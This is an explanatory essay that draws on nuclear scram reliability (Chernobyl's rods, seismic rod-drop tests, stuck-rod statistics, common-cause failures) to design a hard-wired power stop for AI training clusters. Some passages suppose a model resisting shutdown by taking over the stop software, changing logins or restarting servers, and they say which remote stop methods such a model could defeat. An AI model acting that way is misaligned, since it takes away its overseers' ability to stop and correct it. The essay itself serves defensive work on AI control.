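The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, explains the first problem. Most of the rods entered from above, and each had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. The graphite kept water, which absorbs far more neutrons, out of the space the absorber left when it was withdrawn, so that moving the rod had a larger effect. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite was in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the lower water, and the chain reaction in the bottom of the core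 became stronger until the absorber arrived.

Several conditions made this effect worse that night. The operators had withdrawn most of the rods. Calculations reported by Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggest that the reactor had the equivalent of only eight rods in the core just over a minute before the scram, when the required minimum was 15. The operators could not have known this figure, because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The top and bottom of the core were also behaving almost like separate reactors, so absorber entering at the top had little immediate effect at the bottom. More steam in the cooling water also strengthened the chain reaction, which made more steam.

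The rods also took 18 seconds to go from fully out to fully in, because each fitted tightly in its water-filled channel. The operator pressed the button at 1:23:40 a.m., and alarms for rapidly rising power came on three seconds later. At a steady speed, the rods would have covered only a sixth of the distance by then.

At 1:24 the operating log recorded "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped moving. According to a timeline from Paperless Archives, a weaker source that sells document collections, an operator saw that the rods had stopped short and released their drive mechanism to let them fall. This came too late to save the reactor. The surge had probably already burst fuel channels and distorted the core, which would have blocked the rods' path.

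The IAEA does not settle on a single cause. Failing pumps or a broken fuel channel could have started a similar accident, but the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". In its 1986 report, the agency claimed that an automatic trip the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. In its 1992 report, it says this no longer seems valid, because that trip would have moved the same rods.

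Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to change the rods and limit how far operators could withdraw them. Neither happened before the accident, apparently because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

A training cluster could have a milder version of this fault. Job schedulers commonly warn a program before ending it so that it can save its work. If that program is the reason for the stop, the stop command first gives it notice and a little time to act. Testing the command on well-behaved jobs would not reveal this problem.

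### Rods on shaking tables

Most of what engineers know about how control rods behave in earthquakes comes from experiments. In an early one, Fujita, Shinohara and colleagues (*Scram Characteristics of the Control Rods of a Pressurized Water Reactor*, 1987) put a fuel assembly, its control rods and their guide tube in a tank of water and shook them with four hydraulic machines while the rods dropped.

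Japan later ran two larger test programmes. The Nuclear Power Engineering Corporation (NUPEC) tested whether rods would go in during S2, the strongest earthquake that designers had to consider. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) then tested full-size fuel assemblies, rods and drives, with substitutes for the nuclear fuel, well beyond S2 to look for the point of failure. The NRC's *Evaluation of JNES Equipment Fragility Tests* (2011) gives the results of both programmes.

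| | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration, NUPEC | 1.1 g | 1.5 g |
| Peak acceleration, JNES | about 3.2 g | about 3 g |
| Largest sideways fuel movement, NUPEC | about 22 mm | about 34 mm |
| Largest sideways fuel movement, JNES | about 48 mm | about 83 mm |
| Movement at which JNES expected failure (median) | 77 mm | 91 mm |
| Prescribed insertion time | 2.2 s | 1.62 s |

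JNES shook the pressurised-water equipment at up to 3.3 times S2 and the boiling-water equipment at up to 4 times S2, and found no abnormality in either. The failure points in the table are therefore calculated estimates. The expected failure was damage to the guide tubes in the pressurised-water reactor, and fuel hitting the wall around the core in the boiling-water reactor.

The insertion time for the pressurised-water reactor was disputed. In a 2012 reply to Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, NISA, then the country's nuclear regulator, wrote that the rods would go fully in within about 2.2 seconds during ground motion of about 1,560 gal (1.6 g). The campaign group 美浜の会 (Mihama no Kai) checked this against the JNES data in *制御棒ＪＮＥＳ資料に関するノート* (2013), a note for a court case over the Ohi plant. It calculated 2.29 seconds with water flowing, slightly over the limit.

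The 2.2 seconds is the insertion time assumed in the plant's licensing analysis. Exceeding it matters for compliance but much less for safety, because the core is not damaged as soon as a rod takes longer. An earlier NUPEC study found that the core would not be damaged if the rods were in by about eight seconds, when the first pressure relief valve would open. JNES used that figure in its estimate of failure. NISA cited another analysis, for reactors with four cooling loops, that found no problem with a delay of up to 11 seconds. For the largest earthquake considered at Ohi 3 and 4, the plant's owner calculated an insertion time of 1.88 seconds, of which shaking accounted for 0.23.

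NISA reported that the owner saw ample margin in this result because JNES had found that delay tends to grow in proportion to the shaking. That pattern holds only while the fuel springs back to its original shape. *Experimental Investigation of Control Rod Drops into Perturbed Fuel Assemblies* describes how a strong enough impact permanently buckles the spacer grids and moves the guide tubes out of line. After that, delays measured under weaker shaking are a poor guide to delays under stronger shaking. The experimenters measured this displacement and also dropped rods into fuel that they had bent with actuators in flowing water, to find how much bending was acceptable.

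In boiling-water reactors, water has to push the control rods up between fuel assemblies that may be bowing from side to side. *Analysis Model for Seismic Control Rod Insertion System with Two Rods* (Sogo, Koyama and colleagues, 2024) simulates an advanced design in which one pressurised tank drives two rods. When one rod was lighter or had piping that resisted the flow less, it took more of the water and slowed the other, but the fastest and slowest insertion times differed by only about 2%. Even with the fuel swinging 40 mm, the rods went in within about 60% of the allowed time.

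The biggest gap in the Japanese tests is that they did not test the support that holds the rod drives, which is generally the weakest part in American assessments of pressurised-water reactors. Ali, Kennedy and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evaluation of JNES Fragility Tests for Use in Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that JNES mounted the equipment on a very rigid frame, so this support could not have failed. The results are good evidence that rods can get through swaying fuel, but not that everything around the rods would stay in place.

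### Rods in real earthquakes

Real earthquakes test the whole plant, including its supports. On 16 July 2007, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck about 16 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a Japanese plant with seven boiling-water reactors. According to NISA's *The status report of an earthquake in Niigata prefecture* (2007), four were operating, and all four shut down automatically when instruments detected the shaking.

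The earthquake was much stronger than the designers had allowed for. In the east-west direction, the accelerations recorded at the base of the four operating units' reactor buildings were between 1.4 and 3.6 times the S2 design values (Abe and Nakamura, 2019, *Overview of Nuclear SSCs Seismic Verification Ⅰ-2*). The highest ratio was at unit 2, which recorded 606 gal against a design value of 167. NISA's *Outline of IAEA Mission Report* states that the reactors tripped "without problem". Later inspections found no damage to the equipment most important for safety.

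In March 2011, shaking from a magnitude 9.0 earthquake also exceeded the design level at two Japanese plants, though by less. Abe and Nakamura report 607 gal against a design level of 594 at Onagawa 2, and 550 against 438 at Fukushima Daiichi 2. The operating reactors at both plants scrammed. The meltdowns at Fukushima came later, after the plant lost the power it needed for cooling. That August, both reactors at North Anna tripped during an earthquake in Virginia that also exceeded their design level.

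This record is encouraging, but it covers only a few earthquakes. All the Japanese reactors in it were boiling-water types, so North Anna is the only case with rods that fall under gravity. A successful shutdown does not show how close any rod came to sticking. In each case, the peak acceleration recorded at the base of the building was far below the accelerations in the JNES tests, although the two are not directly comparable because shaking usually increases higher up in a building.

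### When the hazard reaches the stop path

An earthquake creates the need for a scram and also bends the paths the rods must take. It affects every rod at once, so a safety margin that allows for one stuck rod offers little protection. At Chernobyl, the power surge that the rods were supposed to stop probably wrecked their channels. Fuel wear, by contrast, is unrelated to the emergency, and plants can check for it in advance.

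One defence is to stop the reactor early. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, shaking triggered the trip before any signs of damage were required. Inserting the rods takes only a couple of seconds, so the sooner they start, the less of the earthquake they have to move through. However, a sensitive trigger causes more false trips, since many of the tremors that set it off will be harmless.

The corresponding hazard for a training run is that a model or an intruder could gain control of the software that carries the stop command. If an operator waited for proof of interference, the command might no longer work. An earlier trigger would help, and so would a breaker that the cluster's software cannot reach. Successful stops on a healthy cluster are weak evidence that a stop would work on a compromised one, much as a rod drop in a still reactor is weak evidence that the rods would drop during an earthquake.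 A test closer to the shaking table would be to deliberately disable or corrupt the scheduler and the management network, then try to stop the run.

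## How often rods stick and what one stuck rod predicts

Salem, Browns Ferry and Chernobyl are well known because something went wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how often scrams fail. Estimating that rate requires counting the successful scrams too. The two quantities that matter are how often a single rod fails to go in and how likely the same cause is to stop other rods. American reactors have a good record on single rods. The risk of a shared cause is much harder to measure, and it matters more because the one-stuck-rod margin covers only one rod.

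### Counting stuck rods

The best counts come from engineers at the Idaho laboratory, who studied American failure reports for the NRC. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, reviewed about 15,000 reports on Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995 and picked out those in which a part had lost, or might have lost, its ability to help shut the reactor down. They divided each part's failures by the number of demands on it, in unplanned trips and in routine tests. They counted a report that was too vague to classify as a fraction of a failure. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1999), in *Reliability Study*, did the same for General Electric boiling-water reactors, using about 7,000 reports.

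| | Westinghouse | General Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on individual rods | 102,088 | 62,365 |
| Possible rod failures (weighted total) | 2 (1.0) | 6 (2.7) |
| Estimated chance that a rod fails, per demand | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Stuck rods that count as a failed scram | 10 or more of 50 | a third or more of 185 |
| Chance that rods or their drives cause a failed scram | 1.2 in a million | 0.25 in a million |
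| Chance that any part of the system does | 22 in a million | 5.8 in a million |
| The same, if operators can also scram by hand | 5.5 in a million | 2.6 in a million |

The estimates for single rods are rough because there were so few failures. The 90% range is 1 in 380,000 to 1 in 24,000 for Westinghouse, and 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 6,000 for General Electric. These ranges overlap, so the data don't prove that hanging rods are more reliable than rods driven up by water. The Westinghouse count may also be too low, because it is unclear whether plants had to report every rod failure to the main database, which stopped taking reports on the rods themselves in March 1994.

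A separate count gives similar results. After Salem, an NRC commissioner asked for a list of every case in which rods had failed to scram properly. *Partial Failures of Control Rod Systems to Scram* (Chiramal, 1985) lists six among the roughly 1,000 unplanned scrams at American reactors in 1983 and 1984, and seven more in tests. General Electric reactors had about 280 of those scrams, and a rod stayed out altogether in two of them. If each rod has a 1 in 20,000 chance of sticking in a scram, a reactor with 185 rods should have a stuck rod in about one scram in 110, or two or three times in 280. Pressurised-water reactors had about 700 scrams and no stuck rods, which also fits. The agreement is only a rough check, since both counts include 1984.

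*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) uses data from 2006 to 2020. It reports 10 control rod failures at pressurised-water reactors in 110 million hours, or about one for every 1,300 years of service by a single rod, and 19 rod drive failures in 145 million hours. These are rates per hour for a general category called failure to operate, so they do not show whether rods now drop more or less reliably than in the 1980s.

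Ma and colleagues still relied on the older studies for relays and other parts of the trip circuits. By then the series also included a 2001 volume on Combustion Engineering reactors, *Reliability Study* by Wierman, Beck and colleagues, and a companion volume from the same year on Babcock & Wilcox reactors. In the pooled data, relays failed 24 times in 974,417 demands.

### Most of the risk is outside the rods

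Rods and drives account for 5.5% of the estimated chance of a failed scram at a Westinghouse reactor and 4% at a General Electric one. Almost all the rest comes from the circuits and valves that should release the rods.

At Westinghouse reactors, the largest contributor to the risk is a circuit card that controls the current to a trip breaker's undervoltage coil. Each of the two sets of trip logic has one card, and if both cards fail, no automatic signal reaches the breakers. Failure of the cards accounts for 46% of the risk, and failure of the breakers themselves for 7%. The manual scram switch bypasses the cards, which is the main reason that allowing for a manual scram cuts the estimated risk by three-quarters.

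In 1989, maintenance work at one plant destroyed both cards at once. Eide and colleagues left the event out of their calculation because the reactor was shut down and staff found the damage before restarting it. Including the event would have raised the estimated chance of a failed automatic scram by 62%. Leaving it out is defensible, but in 1991 staff at a plant restarted the reactor with one card damaged by maintenance and discovered the damage only after an unplanned trip. An estimate that changes this much with one event is accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

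At General Electric reactors, the sensors and their trip circuits contribute 58% of the risk, partly because Eide and colleagues assumed that only two kinds of measurement would trigger a scram. With three, the share falls to about 35%. The units that control the water supply to each rod contribute another 32%, nearly all from sticking pilot valves, the small electrical valves that hold back the air. A pilot valve fails about once in 1,400 demands, 14 times as often as a rod or its drive.

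Plant owners' own estimates for Westinghouse reactors ranged from 1.2 to 180 in a million. Eide and colleagues attributed this spread to different modelling assumptions and generic data rather than to real differences between the plants.

### Why a reactor can run with a bad rod

The one-stuck-rod margin is a statement about the physics of the core. Engineers describe the chain reaction by a multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At steady power k is 1, and below 1 the reaction dies away. The margin requires that

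k (with every rod in except the strongest) < 1

The strongest rod is the one whose absence would raise k the most. Designers calculate which rod this is, and the rules require k to be below 1 by a stated amount.

Chiramal calls one stuck rod "an analyzed condition" and gives it low safety significance because designers have already allowed for it. In March 1983 a rod at Browns Ferry 2 failed to scram during a test because a broken valve blocked its water. The operators drove the rod in with its ordinary drive pressure and repaired the valve. The plant's rules allowed the reactor to run with one inoperable rod. But a rod that stays out uses up this allowance, so the reactor may have no margin for a second stuck rod.

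Most rods are weaker than the strongest one, so a reactor can usually tolerate several stuck rods. Risk studies have therefore used different numbers of stuck rods to define a failed scram. One for the Seabrook plant used two, and an earlier federal study used three. The NRC's 1978 report on failed scrams cited a Westinghouse reactor that would shut down with 25 rods out in most kinds of event, and with 10 out in almost all. Eide and colleagues chose 10 for Westinghouse reactors.

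The location of stuck rods matters as well as their number, because a cluster, like the one on the east side of Browns Ferry 3, can leave one region of the core active when the same number of scattered stuck rods would not.

The effect of a stuck rod also depends on how far it went in. For years, rods at some boiling-water reactors had been settling six inches short of full insertion after a scram, because worn seals let water collect at the end of the stroke. Eisenhut (1981), in *Multi-plant Issue B-56, Control Rods Fail to Fully Insert*, reported a Brookhaven National Laboratory calculation that every rod stopping six inches short would affect the chain reaction less than the strongest rod staying fully out. Eisenhut, an NRC official, therefore treated the problem as routine maintenance, even though it tended to spread to more rods with each scram.

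### How a shared cause changes the odds

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows why engineers worry so much about shared causes. Suppose a reactor has 50 rods and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, the chance that at least one sticks in a scram is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The chance that ten particular rods all stick is 1 in 10^40. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten rods out of 50, so the chance of ten or more sticking is about 1 in 10^30.

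Now suppose that 1% of each rod's failures come from a cause that stops every rod at once. Each rod still fails once in 10,000 demands, and anyone counting stuck rods would see almost no change. But the chance that no rods go in is now

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

Engineers call the 1% a beta factor. Adding more rods of the same kind would not reduce this risk.

With the same numbers, if technicians test a single rod and it sticks, the estimated risk that the shared cause is responsible and no rod would go in rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. It stays there until someone finds the cause. One stuck rod in a full scram is less alarming, because the other 49 have just gone in.

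Real shared causes often affect only some of the rods. Eide and colleagues therefore used a more detailed model, based on "alpha factors", which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one part, exactly two, and so on. In simplified form:

chance of ten or more stuck rods = chance of any stuck rods × share of such events that involve ten or more

By Eide and colleagues' figures for Westinghouse reactors, at least one of 50 rods should stick in about 1 scram in 1,300, and ten or more should stick in about 1 in 800,000. So about 1 in 600 scrams with a stuck rod would have ten or more.

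Nobody has observed that ratio directly. The Westinghouse data contain only two shared-cause events involving rods or drives, and neither had more than two actual or suspected failures. The estimate for ten or more failures depends heavily on how failures clustered in other parts of the protection system. This is a reasonable use of scarce data, but it assumes that rods share faults in much the same way as relays and circuit cards do.

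The General Electric data provide more evidence, with 22 events in which two or more rods or drives had, or may have had, a fault in common. Most were small, and the largest, in 1984 and 1985, involved wear rather than outright failure. In 1988, however, ten rods failed to go in because parts of the fuel supports were pinching them. If rods failed independently at 1 in 20,000, the chance of ten sticking together would be about 1 in 10^27, so this one event rules out independence.

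Even large countries have too few of these events to analyse well on their own, so several have pooled their records. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Failures of Control Rod Drive Assemblies* (2013) draws on 169 events from 1980 to 2003. Some countries' records are incomplete, so the total can't be turned into a rate, but it does show that shared faults in rod drives have happened repeatedly.

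Shared causes account for about 95% of the estimated chance that the whole system will fail to scram the reactor at Westinghouse plants, and more than 99.9% at General Electric plants. Independent faults add little to it because the designers included backup components to cover them.

### The slow rods at Susquehanna

Chiramal's report describes how, in 1984, staff at Susquehanna 1, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania, missed an early sign of a shared fault.

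The reactor scrammed on 13 June. All the rods went in, but one group of four neighbouring rods took longer than the rules allowed. The staff overlooked this, and on 25 June they used the timings from that scram as evidence that the plant met its testing requirements.

On 6 October, during a scram-time test that the plant ran every 120 days, four rods failed to scram and several others hesitated or went in slowly. Two of the four that failed were among the four rods that had been slow in June. If four of the reactor's 185 rods failed at random, two or more of them would be from that group only about once in 480 times.

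The fault was in the pilot valves. When one loses its current, a small disc should move away from an exhaust port and let the air out. At Susquehanna the disc holders were made of polyurethane, which had stuck to the port. General Electric thought that heat, time, and oil or water in the air supply had probably caused this. Every pilot valve on unit 1 had polyurethane holders, as did about half of those on unit 2. The owner shut down both reactors and replaced the holders with ones made of a tougher, more heat-resistant material.

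The NRC had also warned plants earlier, in March 1980, that oil in the air supply could damage the rubber seals in valves from the same manufacturer. Susquehanna's owner checked in 1981 and found several valves with that kind of rubber, some of which had already failed. The review missed the scram pilot valves because their seals were made of polyurethane. The staff had searched for the material named in the notice, but oil in the air could damage other kinds of seal too.

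The most serious pilot-valve event in Eide and colleagues' data was in 1984 and involved unsuitable seating material in 183 of 187 valves. It is probably the Susquehanna event, since the date and cause match. Most of the valves had not yet failed, and Eide and colleagues counted each as half a failure. Even so, this event is the main reason pilot valves contribute so much to their estimate for General Electric reactors. Four smaller events followed in the 1990s, some with the same kind of fault, which led Eide and colleagues to doubt how well the industry was learning from experience.

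### How much a successful test proves

If a system has worked every time so far, simple arithmetic gives a limit on how unreliable it can be. Suppose it fails with probability p on each demand. The chance of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995 without a failure of the whole system. By the rule of three, the chance of failure per trip is probably below 3/1,845, or about 1 in 600. That limit is about 70 times the estimate of 22 in a million. Confirming the estimate from experience alone would take about 136,000 trips without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which makes it depend heavily on their assumptions about shared causes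 of failure.

A larger record gives different failure rates depending on what one includes. A 1976 study for the American power industry counted 110,000 trips without a failure, 75,000 of them in naval reactors, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate of 27 per million trips. In 1973, government analysts had included the failures at Hanford and Kahl and arrived at 69 per million.

The number of demands also depends on what is being tested. The 102,088 demands on Westinghouse rods provide a lot of evidence about single rods. But 50 rods usually drop together, so the data cover only about 2,000 scrams that could reveal a cause that keeps all the rods from dropping. Similarly, switching off 10,000 servers with one command tests the servers 10,000 times but the command only once. An operator who ran a successful drill on a cluster every month for ten years would have 120 tests of its full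 stop path, and could claim with 95% confidence that the path fails less than 2.5% of the time.

This rule holds only if the tests resemble the real demand and the system stays the same. If a stop path passes 100 drills and then gets a firmware update, those drills are much weaker evidence that it will work.

Frequent testing has a second benefit, which is to shorten the time a hidden fault can last. If faults appear at a constant rate and each test finds them, a part is broken for an average of half the interval between tests:

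chance of being broken when needed ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Rods at pressurised-water reactors have recently failed about once in 10 million hours. At that rate, the chance that a rod fails when needed is roughly 1 in 29,000 if it is tested monthly and 1 in 1,600 if it is tested every 18 months. Westinghouse plants move each rod a short way every month, and time a full drop at each refuelling or every 18 months. The monthly test should detect a rod that is jammed where it stands, but not one that would bind further down, as in the fuel problems of 1996.

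Plants can find a widespread fault by testing only a sample of their rods. General Electric plants had to scram-test 10% of their rods every four months, and Eide and colleagues believed that this had helped to catch valve problems before they became catastrophic. Their belief is supported by the probability of detection. If a fault would stop a third of 185 rods, a random sample of 19 has a better than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. If it would stop only four, the chance is about 35%. A sample of this size will often miss a fault that affects only a few rods, but a reactor can tolerate a few stuck rods. An operator could check a large cluster's servers in the same way, a few at a time, without stopping the training run for long.

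### When one stuck rod is a warning

Most stuck rods have purely local causes. Chiramal's list has eight events in which a single rod stuck, and he judged seven of them to be random. At Surry 1, for example, a loose spring lay in the rod's path, and at Quad Cities 2 someone had left a valve in the wrong position.

The eighth was at Ko-Ri 5, a new reactor in South Korea. A guide screw had fallen out of one rod's drive and jammed it. When staff checked the neighbouring reactor, Ko-Ri 6, they found some of the same screws only finger-tight. Seven American reactors, most of them not yet running, used the same type of drive. One case in eight is a far higher proportion than 1 in 600, but the two measure different things, because at Ko-Ri only one rod had stuck, though many drives may have shared a weakness. With only eight cases, the true proportion could be anywhere from under 1% to about half.

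Ko-Ri differed from the other seven in what people found when they inspected similar parts. At La Crosse, a small reactor in Wisconsin, a missing retaining pin had let a ball bearing come loose and jam a rod. Staff opened three other drives and found them in good condition. At Dresden 3, a valve had come apart and blocked a rod's water, so the owner inspected the same valves on 10% of the rods and found no more damage. The same model had failed in the same way at Browns Ferry 2 the year before. Chiramal still called both failures random, because American reactors had nearly 30,000 of these valves and he knew of only two such cases.

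Chiramal's judgement is less convincing for Monticello, where several rods took nearly ten seconds to go in after workers had replaced large sections of the reactor's piping. Fibres left in the water had clogged the screens in the rod drives. He counts this among the random failures, but dirty water reaches every drive, and the plant eventually fitted or modified screens in 121 of them.

In November 1983, two control rods at Peach Bottom 3 were slow to insert. Thread-locking adhesive had crept into a pilot valve for each rod and made it stick. Workers had used the adhesive on all the pilot valves, so the two slow rods were a sign that others could stick too. Both rods went in only because the backup scram valves released the air. Inspectors had found those backup valves useless at the same plant three years earlier, after the Browns Ferry incident.

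Several rods sticking at once is even stronger evidence. In June 1984, six of the 37 pairs of rods at Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, failed to drop, even after the shift supervisor pulled the fuses to cut their power. The operators had to drive them in with motors. During the investigation, staff tested two hoppers from the separate backup system, which was supposed to release neutron-absorbing material into the core. One released only half its load.

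In these cases, a stuck or slow rod was a warning that others might also fail when the cause was a part that every rod had, made of the same material and maintained the same way, or something the rods shared, such as air or water. The warning was stronger when other rods were also slow or when the same rods malfunctioned twice. Such warnings are useful only if someone notices them, and at Quad Cities 2 the operators took 30 minutes to realise that a rod was still fully out.

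When the cause of a stuck rod is unknown, the safer assumption is that other rods share it. The NRC took this approach in the 1970s, after inspectors found cracks in a type of tube in the control rod drives of some boiling-water reactors, according to its *BWR Control Rod Drive Mechanical Failures*. None of the cracks had stopped a rod, but from then on a plant that found an inoperable rod had to shut down within 48 hours unless it could show that a broken tube of this type was not the cause.

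A cluster operator could adopt a similar rule for a server that ignores a command to switch off. Until the operator knows the cause, it is prudent to test the command on a sample of other servers with the same firmware and to assume that the command may not stop the cluster.

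## Stopping a training cluster by cutting its power

A server that doesn't respond to a shutdown command still stops when it loses power. But engineers design data centres to keep servers running through almost any power interruption, so cutting the power in the wrong place won't stop them.

### From the grid to the accelerator

A large cluster usually draws power from the transmission grid at 100,000 volts or more. Transformers on the site lower the voltage in stages, and large circuit breakers divide the supply between buildings and halls. The current then passes through a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the low-voltage direct current that accelerators use. ABB's *Powering the AI Revolution*, a manufacturer's article, puts the load of a modern AI rack at 30 to 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional one. Backup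 generators connect upstream of the UPS. Some sites also have their own power plant, which may run all the time.

When the grid voltage fails or dips, the UPS takes over instantly. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three types in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). A central UPS switches 2 to 5 megawatts of load to a bank of batteries, which last long enough to start a generator. Other sites put a UPS of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A rotary UPS supplies power from a flywheel until a diesel engine starts.

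On 10 July 2024, a faulty transmission line in Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disappeared from the grid. The data centres' own equipment had disconnected the load, not the utility. Many of the sites had controls that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the load to backup power until someone moved it back by hand. Most of it stayed off the grid for hours. The data centres had only changed their source of power, although to the grid operators it looked like a mass shutdown.

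If someone opened the breaker between a cluster and the grid, the training run would probably continue on batteries and then on generators until the fuel ran out. If staff also prevented the generators from starting, the run would continue until the batteries were flat, usually within minutes.

Cutting the power between a central UPS and the servers stops them almost at once, because the capacitors in their power supplies hold only a fraction of a second's energy. However, the cut has to cover every route by which power reaches the servers. A UPS normally has a bypass, so that technicians can service it without turning off the servers. Many servers also have two power supplies on separate routes, either of which can carry the full load. A route left connected would defeat the stop, much as the second supply to the coils did at Hanford.

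Batteries inside the racks are harder to deal with. Each supplies 3 to 4 kilowatts, so a rack would need roughly 10 to 30 of them, and a cluster of a thousand racks could have 10,000 to 30,000. Stopping the servers immediately would require a breaker between each battery and its load. It may be simpler to cut the power upstream of the racks, lock out the generators and accept a delay of some minutes while the batteries run down.

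Some newer data center designs distribute direct current, which is harder to interrupt. Alternating current passes through zero many times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc between its opening contacts. With direct current, the breaker has to force the current to zero, as Siemens' *Protections for Data Centers Powered by Direct Current* explains. Ships and railways already use direct current, so choosing the right breaker solves this problem.

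### What each switch depends on

Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, intended mainly to protect people from fire and electric shock. In the traditional circuit, pressing the button sends voltage to a shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker. *Emergency Power Off* (2022), a note from the power equipment maker MTE, calls this circuit rugged and unlikely to trip by accident. But a blown fuse, a loose wire or a failed control supply will disable it, and the fault may go unnoticed for weeks or months.

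If a hidden fault disables the button once in 20 years on average and staff test the button once a year, the formula in the previous section implies that the button will be out of order about 2.5% of the time. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.2%.

Staff can also switch off servers remotely. They can use a networked rack switch, which is a power strip with outlets that respond to commands, or out-of-band management, which sends commands to a separate controller in each server.

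| | What must work | If the signal is lost | Who can undo the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off button with shunt trip | Button, wiring, control supply, coil, breaker | Servers stay on | Someone who can close the breaker |
| Power-off button with undervoltage release | Button, release, breaker, and no stray voltage on the coil | Servers stop | Someone who can close the breaker |
| Networked rack switch | Network, login system, firmware, relay | Outlets usually stay on | Anyone with the login, including a program |
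| Out-of-band management | Management network, login system, firmware in each server | Servers stay on | Anyone with the login, including a program |

The two remote methods are convenient because they can switch off one server and leave the others running. But stopping a whole cluster this way takes thousands of commands, and the firmware that carries them out may have the same bug across servers. An intruder or a misbehaving model that obtained the login could also change the password beforehand or turn the servers back on afterwards. These methods are useful for ordinary work and as an extra layer of protection, but a stop that must work against hostile software should not depend on them.

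### Breakers that trip on losing power

A breaker can have a shunt trip, an undervoltage release, or both, as at Salem. The undervoltage release is the de-energise-to-trip type. Clipsal's *What is the difference between a shunt and undervoltage trip* (2025) describes one that opens the breaker when its supply falls below 35% of the rated voltage.

According to XBRELE, a maker of electrical equipment, data centres often prefer shunt trips because a brief dip in the control supply could set off an undervoltage release and cause an outage. Petrochemical plants typically require undervoltage releases for motors in hazardous areas. The data centres' preference makes sense for a business that sells continuous service, but an existing power-off button may well be the wrong starting point for a dependable AI stop as a result.

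MTE suggests adding a capacitor to reduce false trips while keeping the safer design. The capacitor keeps the undervoltage coil energised for about 15 seconds, long enough for a generator to start, which typically takes 10. It has to be on the supply side of the button, so that pressing the button still cuts off the coil immediately. On the coil side, it would hold the breaker closed after someone pressed the button.

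A breaker can still seize or weld shut, whichever release it has. Reactor trip breakers provide some of the best evidence on how often breakers fail to open. According to Eide and colleagues' figures for Westinghouse reactors, both breakers in a pair fail together about 1.5 times in a million demands.

That estimate is for breakers that plants test regularly, but a data-centre breaker may stay closed for years. Salem's two neglected breakers failed together twice in one week. The NRC has compiled records of shared-cause failures among medium-voltage, 480-volt and direct-current breakers in nuclear plants. Data centres use the same broad classes of breaker, so an operator could use these records to learn how they tend to fail together.

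### A hard-wired stop

Factories have long needed emergency stops that work whatever a machine's software is doing. Two international standards for machinery, IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850, contain emergency-stop rules that would suit a cluster, though neither was written for one. IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop either to remove power immediately (category 0) or to bring the machine to rest under control and then remove power (category 1). ISO 13850 requires the stop to override the machine's other functions and to hold until someone resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine.

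The illustrative design below applies these rules to a cluster with a central UPS. No company is known to use it.

A loop of wire carries a small direct current through a chain of closed contacts to an undervoltage release on every breaker that feeds accelerators. Each contact belongs to a trigger, such as a button in the control room or a relay operated by an automatic monitor. The breakers stay closed only while current flows, so opening any contact or cutting the wire opens them all. The loop has no processor, network or software, and therefore no learned component.

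Each feeder has its own breaker, and a larger breaker sits upstream of them, just below the point where the UPS and its bypass join. Opening either all the feeder breakers or the upstream breaker stops the servers. Servers with two supply routes need this arrangement on both. The upstream breaker has a shunt trip with its own battery and preferably comes from a different manufacturer than the feeder breakers.

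When the loop loses current, a relay drops out and stays out until someone turns a key at a local panel. The motors that close the breakers get their power through this relay, so no remote command can close the breakers until then. This protects against well-meaning staff as well as people trying to defeat the stop. Data Center Knowledge's *A Guide to Data Center Circuit Breaker Design and Deployment* explains that staff usually need to reset a tripped breaker quickly, before the UPS runs down and the servers crash. Doing so out of habit after a deliberate stop would be harmful.

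Separate meters check that the current to the accelerators has stopped. If any feeder is still live after a few seconds, a timer opens the breaker on the site's incoming supply and locks out the generators. This is modeled on Hanford's backup.

The meters should also detect current flowing back into the grid. According to preliminary findings from the utility Dominion, included in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, one data centre fed current back into a faulty transmission line three times.

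If the loop's wires on either side of a button touch, current can bypass the button and keep the releases energised even when the button is pressed. Two separate loops, either of which can trip the breakers, would protect against this, and comparing them would reveal the fault.

An operator would also have to choose between the two categories of stop. A category 1 stop could give the training program a minute to save a checkpoint before a hard-wired timer cut the power. That would be sensible for a fire or a flood. If the operator suspected the model, category 0 would be safer, because a minute's warning might be too long.

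### Forty feeders and one upstream breaker

Suppose a cluster has 40 feeders, and each feeder's breaker fails to open once in 1,000 demands. These are round numbers chosen for the example. If the breakers fail independently, the chance that at least one feeder stays live is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^40 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%

An upstream breaker that is just as reliable makes a large difference, because a feeder now stays live only if the upstream breaker fails too:

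0.001 × 0.039 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 25,000

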